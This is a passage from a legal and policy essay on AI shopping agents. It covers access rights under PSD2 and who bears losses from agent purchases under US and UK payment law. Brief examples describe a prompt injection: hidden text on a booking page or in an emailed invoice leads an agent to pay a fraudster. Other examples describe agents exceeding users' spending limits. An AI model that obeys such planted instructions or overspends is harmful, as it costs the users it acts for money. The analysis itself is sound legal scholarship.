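Goldman warns that if websites could enforce any restriction in their terms, people might have to check for permission before visiting each one. But he also recognises that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and that website owners need some power to exclude visitors so they can fend off attacks. He expects them to claim more of this power than they need.

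Even if Ana is free to choose her tools, the airline does not have to make them work. The August ruling lifted a court order against Perplexity but did not require Amazon to admit the Assistant. Amazon blocked Muse the following month without needing an injunction. To guarantee an assistant access, the law would have to require the company that runs the website to allow it.

### The right of access in open banking

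European payment law imposes such a duty on banks. Under Article 66 of PSD2, a customer who can access her payment account online has the right to use a payment initiation service. The bank cannot require the firm providing the service to sign a contract with it first. It also cannot treat the firm's payment orders worse than the customer's own without an objective reason.

In return, the firm needs authorisation from a regulator, must identify itself to the bank each time it starts a payment, and may not use the customer's data for other purposes. The bank can refuse access if it has objective, documented reasons to suspect unauthorised or fraudulent use, but must report the refusal to the regulator.

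These rules remove the problem behind the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Perplexity had little reason to identify its agent to Amazon, which would use the information to block it. A payment firm can safely identify itself to a bank because the bank may not refuse it access simply for being a third party.

PSD2 covers only payment accounts, so it does not help Ana's assistant get into an airline's website. Legislators could create a broader right to delegate that let customers use an approved agent on any website where they have an account. The agent would have to identify itself and prove the customer's permission, and the website could refuse it only for reasons such as fraud or excessive traffic.

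Such a right would require more of shops than PSD2 requires of banks. A bank only has to carry out a payment order that states the amount and the payee. A shop would have to let software search its pages, which it designs partly to sell advertising and promote its own products. Somebody would also have to approve the agents, and a small shop might struggle to handle the traffic.

The case for a right to delegate is stronger when the customer already has business with the company. If an airline turns Ana's assistant away before she has bought anything, she can use another airline or book the flight herself. But if she already holds a ticket and wants her assistant to change it, only that airline can make the change.

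## Who bears the loss when a purchase was permitted but not wanted

Even if an airline allows Ana's assistant to buy tickets, it has no duty to take back one she dislikes. She loses the £560 unless somebody else has to pay. Wagman calls a purchase like hers "authorized, delivered, and wrong". In Wagman's example, an agent plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget, and every seller supplies exactly what the agent orders. But the agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags.

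Most refund rules address other problems, such as theft and sellers who fail to deliver. It helps to compare Ana's late flight with three other ways of losing money:

- **Stolen card:** a thief copies Ana's card number and buys himself a flight.
- **Exceeded limit:** the assistant pays £620, although Ana set a £600 ceiling.
- **Misreading:** the assistant pays £560 for the flight that misses the opening session.
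- **Deceived agent:** hidden text on a hotel booking page leads the assistant to pay a £200 deposit to a fraudster.

| | American debit payment | American credit card | British payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen card | Bank, apart from $50 or more depending on when Ana reports it | Card issuer, apart from $50 at most | Bank, apart from £35 at most, unless Ana was grossly negligent |
| Exceeded limit | Probably Ana | Probably Ana, unless the airline could see her limit | Unsettled |
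| Misreading | Ana | Very probably Ana | Probably Ana |
| Deceived agent | Unsettled, but probably Ana if the assistant sent the money itself | Probably not Ana, if she disputes the charge in time | Unsettled for bank transfers |

### American debit payments

Regulation E limits what a consumer can lose through an unauthorised transfer. According to *AI in banking*, an article from the banking software company Backbase, the limit is $50 if she reports the problem within two days, and her liability grows the longer she waits. Some banks promise more protection. Wells Fargo, for example, does not hold customers responsible for unauthorised card transactions they report promptly.

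A transfer is unauthorised under section 1005.2(m) if someone other than the consumer started it, that person had no actual authority to do so, and the consumer received no benefit. The thief's purchase of a flight meets all three conditions.

The section excludes transfers by anyone the consumer has given her card, password or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary applies the exclusion to a relative or colleague who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. If Ana lent Ben her debit card to book a trip for up to £600 and he spent £620, she would bear the full £620.

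It probably does not help Ana that the exclusion refers to a person and a program is not one. If the assistant is her tool, she started the transfer herself. If the company behind the assistant counts as the person who started it, she gave that company access to her account. She also received a seat on the flight, which is a benefit even if it cost too much.

The exclusion would also leave Ana with the loss from the late flight, even if a court adopted the agency view and found that the assistant had no actual authority to book it.

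A narrower credential, such as a ChatGPT Wallet token for a single approved purchase, might change the result. If a fault let the agent pay without the user's approval, she could argue that she never gave it access. How section 1005.2(m) applies to such tokens is unsettled.

Under American law, a transfer is unauthorised if a fraudster tricks someone into revealing her password and then empties her account, but not if he tricks her into sending the money herself. An assistant that leaks Ana's card number puts her in much the same position as a victim of theft. If the assistant sends the £200 itself, her bank can reply that the payment came from her, or from someone she had given access to.

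### American credit cards

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder receives no benefit.

The airline could not see the £600 limit in Ana's private conversation, so the assistant probably had apparent authority to spend £620. If the airline had received the limit in a signed AP2 mandate, it could hardly claim that it reasonably believed she had agreed to £620. Ana would still have to show that she received no benefit, perhaps by refusing the ticket at once.

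She can also dispute a billing error, which includes a charge for something that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. She must normally write to the card issuer within 60 days of the statement that first shows the charge. This should let her recover the £200 deposit if she never gets a hotel room, whether or not the assistant had authority to pay.

It offers little help with the late flight, because the airline is ready to carry her as agreed. She might argue that she never accepted that ticket, but her assistant accepted it for her, and Regulation Z does not address acceptance by software.

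Her rights can therefore depend on which card the assistant uses. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) highlights this difference in its report on a panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, which runs payment systems for American banks.

### British and European payments

When a bank refunds a payment the payer did not consent to, the payer may still have to bear up to £35 of the loss in Britain or €50 in the EU. She gets no refund if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

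British and EU law have no equivalent of the American exclusion for people the customer gave access to. Ana can therefore argue that her consent stopped at £600, so the £620 payment was unauthorised. Her bank can answer that it never agreed to enforce a limit she typed to an assistant. If she gave the assistant her banking password, the bank might also call that gross negligence, because customers must take reasonable steps to keep their passwords safe. The law is unsettled on which side would win.

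The late flight was within her limit, so she would probably bear the £560. British credit card issuers share a seller's liability for breach of contract on many purchases over £100, but the airline has not breached its contract. Her one remaining argument is the technical one that her arrangement with an AI company may not be consent in the form agreed with her bank or card issuer. If it isn't, every payment by the assistant might be unauthorised, including those she was pleased with. A court would probably be reluctant to order refunds for all of them.

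*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, considers a case in which an agent is deceived. A very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing a hidden instruction to the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends him the money.

The business could argue that it never consented to this payment. The bank can reply that the business consented in advance by setting up the agent. RUSI points out that permission to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details is narrower than permission to choose recipients, and that the rules do not make clear which permission a customer gives by setting up an agent.

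Britain also has a scheme, begun in October 2024, that reimburses consumers, charities and very small businesses when fraudsters trick them into making bank transfers. The business may not qualify, because the fraudster must "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here he deceived only software. RUSI concludes that such a payment may qualify for neither kind of protection.

The bank's position would be hard to defend if it relied on both gaps. To show that the business authorised the payment, the bank has to treat the agent's instruction as the business's own. It cannot then consistently say that deceiving the agent did not deceive the business. A regulator could remove the doubt by extending the definition to cover fraud on software that acts for a consumer.

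### Banks' terms for AI agents

American banks began to address the question in their contracts in late 2026. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens joined JPMorgan and Bank of America in making customers responsible for what outside AI agents do with their accounts. Citi's terms apply even if someone hacks the agent, but they exempt Citi's own agents.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced a clause on outside AI tools that applies from 24 November. According to the wording quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), the clause treats an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you".

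Banks have some reason for concern. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays an Axios report that some agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report. In June, two industry leaders warned that banks did not design their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer, according to Pape's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026).

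The new terms may change less than they seem to, because American law does not let a consumer sign away her rights under Regulation E. If her agent books a late flight or exceeds her limit, the exclusion in section 1005.2(m) probably leaves the loss with her anyway. The terms matter more if a hacker steals her password from the company behind her agent. She gave the password to that company, not to the hacker, so the exclusion does not clearly cover his transfers. If it doesn't cover them, Citi cannot use its contract to make her pay for them.

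Regulators are looking into bank terms that put AI agent losses on customers. In early December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) described reports of wider scrutiny. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) then reported that California was examining whether major banks were shifting these losses unfairly.

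### Whether UETA lets Ana undo the purchase

A buyer who cannot recover her money from a bank might try to escape her contract with the seller. Section 10(2) of UETA lets an individual do this if she made an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent and the agent provided no way to prevent or correct it.

Suppose Ana buys a ticket herself in an American state, types 11 passengers instead of 1, and the airline's website takes payment without showing her a summary. She can undo the purchase if she promptly tells the airline that she made an error and did not intend to be bound, takes reasonable steps to return the tickets, and has not used them. The airline cannot exclude this right by contract.

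Section 10(2) applies only if the user made the error. In its official comment, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws limits the rule to human error and classes an electronic agent's mistake as a "system error", which the parties must resolve under section 10(1) or the law of mistake. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* applies the rule to shopping agents without this limit. It argues that individuals may be able to avoid an agent's purchases if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, "even if the user made the error".

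Ana could not use section 10(2) to undo the late booking. The assistant chose the flight, so the error was not hers. The assistant is also her electronic agent rather than the airline's, and she did not deal directly with the airline's website. If the website displayed a summary before payment, it offered a chance to correct the order, even though only software processed the summary. Section 10 also covers only errors in a transmission between the parties, and the airline received exactly the order the assistant sent.

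She would have a better argument if she had typed "21 May" instead of "12 May" and the assistant had booked the trip without repeating the date to her. That would be a human error, and she could describe the assistant as the electronic agent of the company that runs it. But even if this argument released her from an obligation to the company, it might not release her from her contract with the airline.

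Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* relies instead on section 10(1), which covers a security procedure that both parties agreed to use. If one party follows the procedure and the other doesn't, the party that followed it can undo an error that the other would have detected by following it. In Consumer Reports' example, a shopper and a retailer agree on a spending limit for her agent. If the retailer doesn't check the limit and the agent overspends, she may be able to reverse the purchase.

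Section 10(1) covers machine errors as well as human ones, so it is more promising for someone who uses an agent. It might help Ana with the £620 ticket if the airline had agreed to check her limit, although a court would have to accept that overspending was an error in transmission. It would not help with the £560 ticket, because that ticket would have passed the check. For that purchase she would have only the general law of mistake, and the airline had no reason to know she had made a mistake.

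### Proposals for allocating the loss

Wagman lists five parties who might bear the loss from a misread request: the user, the agent's provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options, and the company that processed the payment. No rule yet determines which of them should bear it. The main proposals would give people different reasons to be careful.

| Rule | What it encourages users to do | What it encourages providers to do | What it encourages merchants to do |
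|---|---|---|---|
| The provider pays if its agent exceeds instructions | State limits clearly, but perhaps check purchases less | Enforce limits, keep records and refuse vague requests | Accept agents more readily, if refund claims go to providers |
| Whoever could have prevented the loss most cheaply pays | Answer the agent's questions and read its proposals | Show users the terms they are likely to care about | Publish terms that software can read, and check signed limits |
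| The provider pays for defects in its product | Keep evidence of what went wrong | Test models before release and after updates | Test any agent they supply themselves |
| Contracts and insurance decide | Compare terms, buy cover or limit an agent's access | Disclaim liability, or offer cover to attract users | Bargain over refunds, or refuse agents without cover |

PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney said at the Clearing House conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This was an opinion, not a rule, but there is a good argument for it. A bank may see what the software spent without seeing what the user permitted, whereas the provider received the user's request and controls the software. Consumer Reports says that if the provider counts as the user's legal agent, it might also owe the user a duty to act competently.

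The provider would clearly have to pay for the £620 ticket. It would have to pay for the late flight only if "for the conference" was an instruction about arrival time. The rule could also lead providers to restate requests narrowly. If Ana had approved a summary that gave only the city, the dates and the price limit, the provider could say that its agent had followed her instructions.

Wagman suggests asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. When the card industry introduced chips, it similarly made a party that had not adopted them bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade.

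Suppose one booking in 200 goes wrong as Ana's did and costs the user £560. The expected loss is £2.80 per booking. If showing users the arrival time before payment would prevent 80% of these mistakes, it would save £2.24 per booking. That is very likely more than it would cost the provider to display the time and the user to read it. Ana would need much longer to think of every condition in advance, and the airline does not know why she is travelling. On these figures, the provider should pay for her ticket if it did not show her the arrival time, but she should bear the loss if it did and she approved the flight.

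Making this calculation for every disputed purchase would be expensive. Fixed rules based on it would be cheaper to apply, such as making the provider pay if its agent bought a non-refundable ticket without showing the user the itinerary. Fraud may need a rule that splits the loss, because the provider can make its agent harder to deceive and the fraudster's bank can close his account. The British reimbursement scheme already splits the cost between the sending and receiving banks, and legislators could add providers to it.

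Product liability law is better suited to dangerous defects than to unwanted tickets. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, and Ana has only lost money. Even if the law covered her loss, she would have to show that the assistant was defective, and one poor choice of flight does not prove that. Repeated failures in the provider's own tests would be better evidence.

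Companies can also use contracts to settle who bears the loss, as the banks have begun to do. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts might find a provider's disclaimer unconscionable if it puts all responsibility on users, and refuse to enforce it. Wagman warns that private standards are weak on liability because every company involved would prefer somebody else to pay. Contract terms can also distort customers' choices. Citi's exemption gives customers a reason to use the bank's own agent even if another is more reliable.

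Insurance could spread the losses more widely. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* reports that American Express is introducing Agent Purchase Protection for transactions by AI agents. On the figures above, an insurer would need £2.80 per booking to cover claims like Ana's, and more to cover its own costs. It could charge less for agents that show users the itinerary before booking, but it would have to exclude claims from people who had changed their minds.
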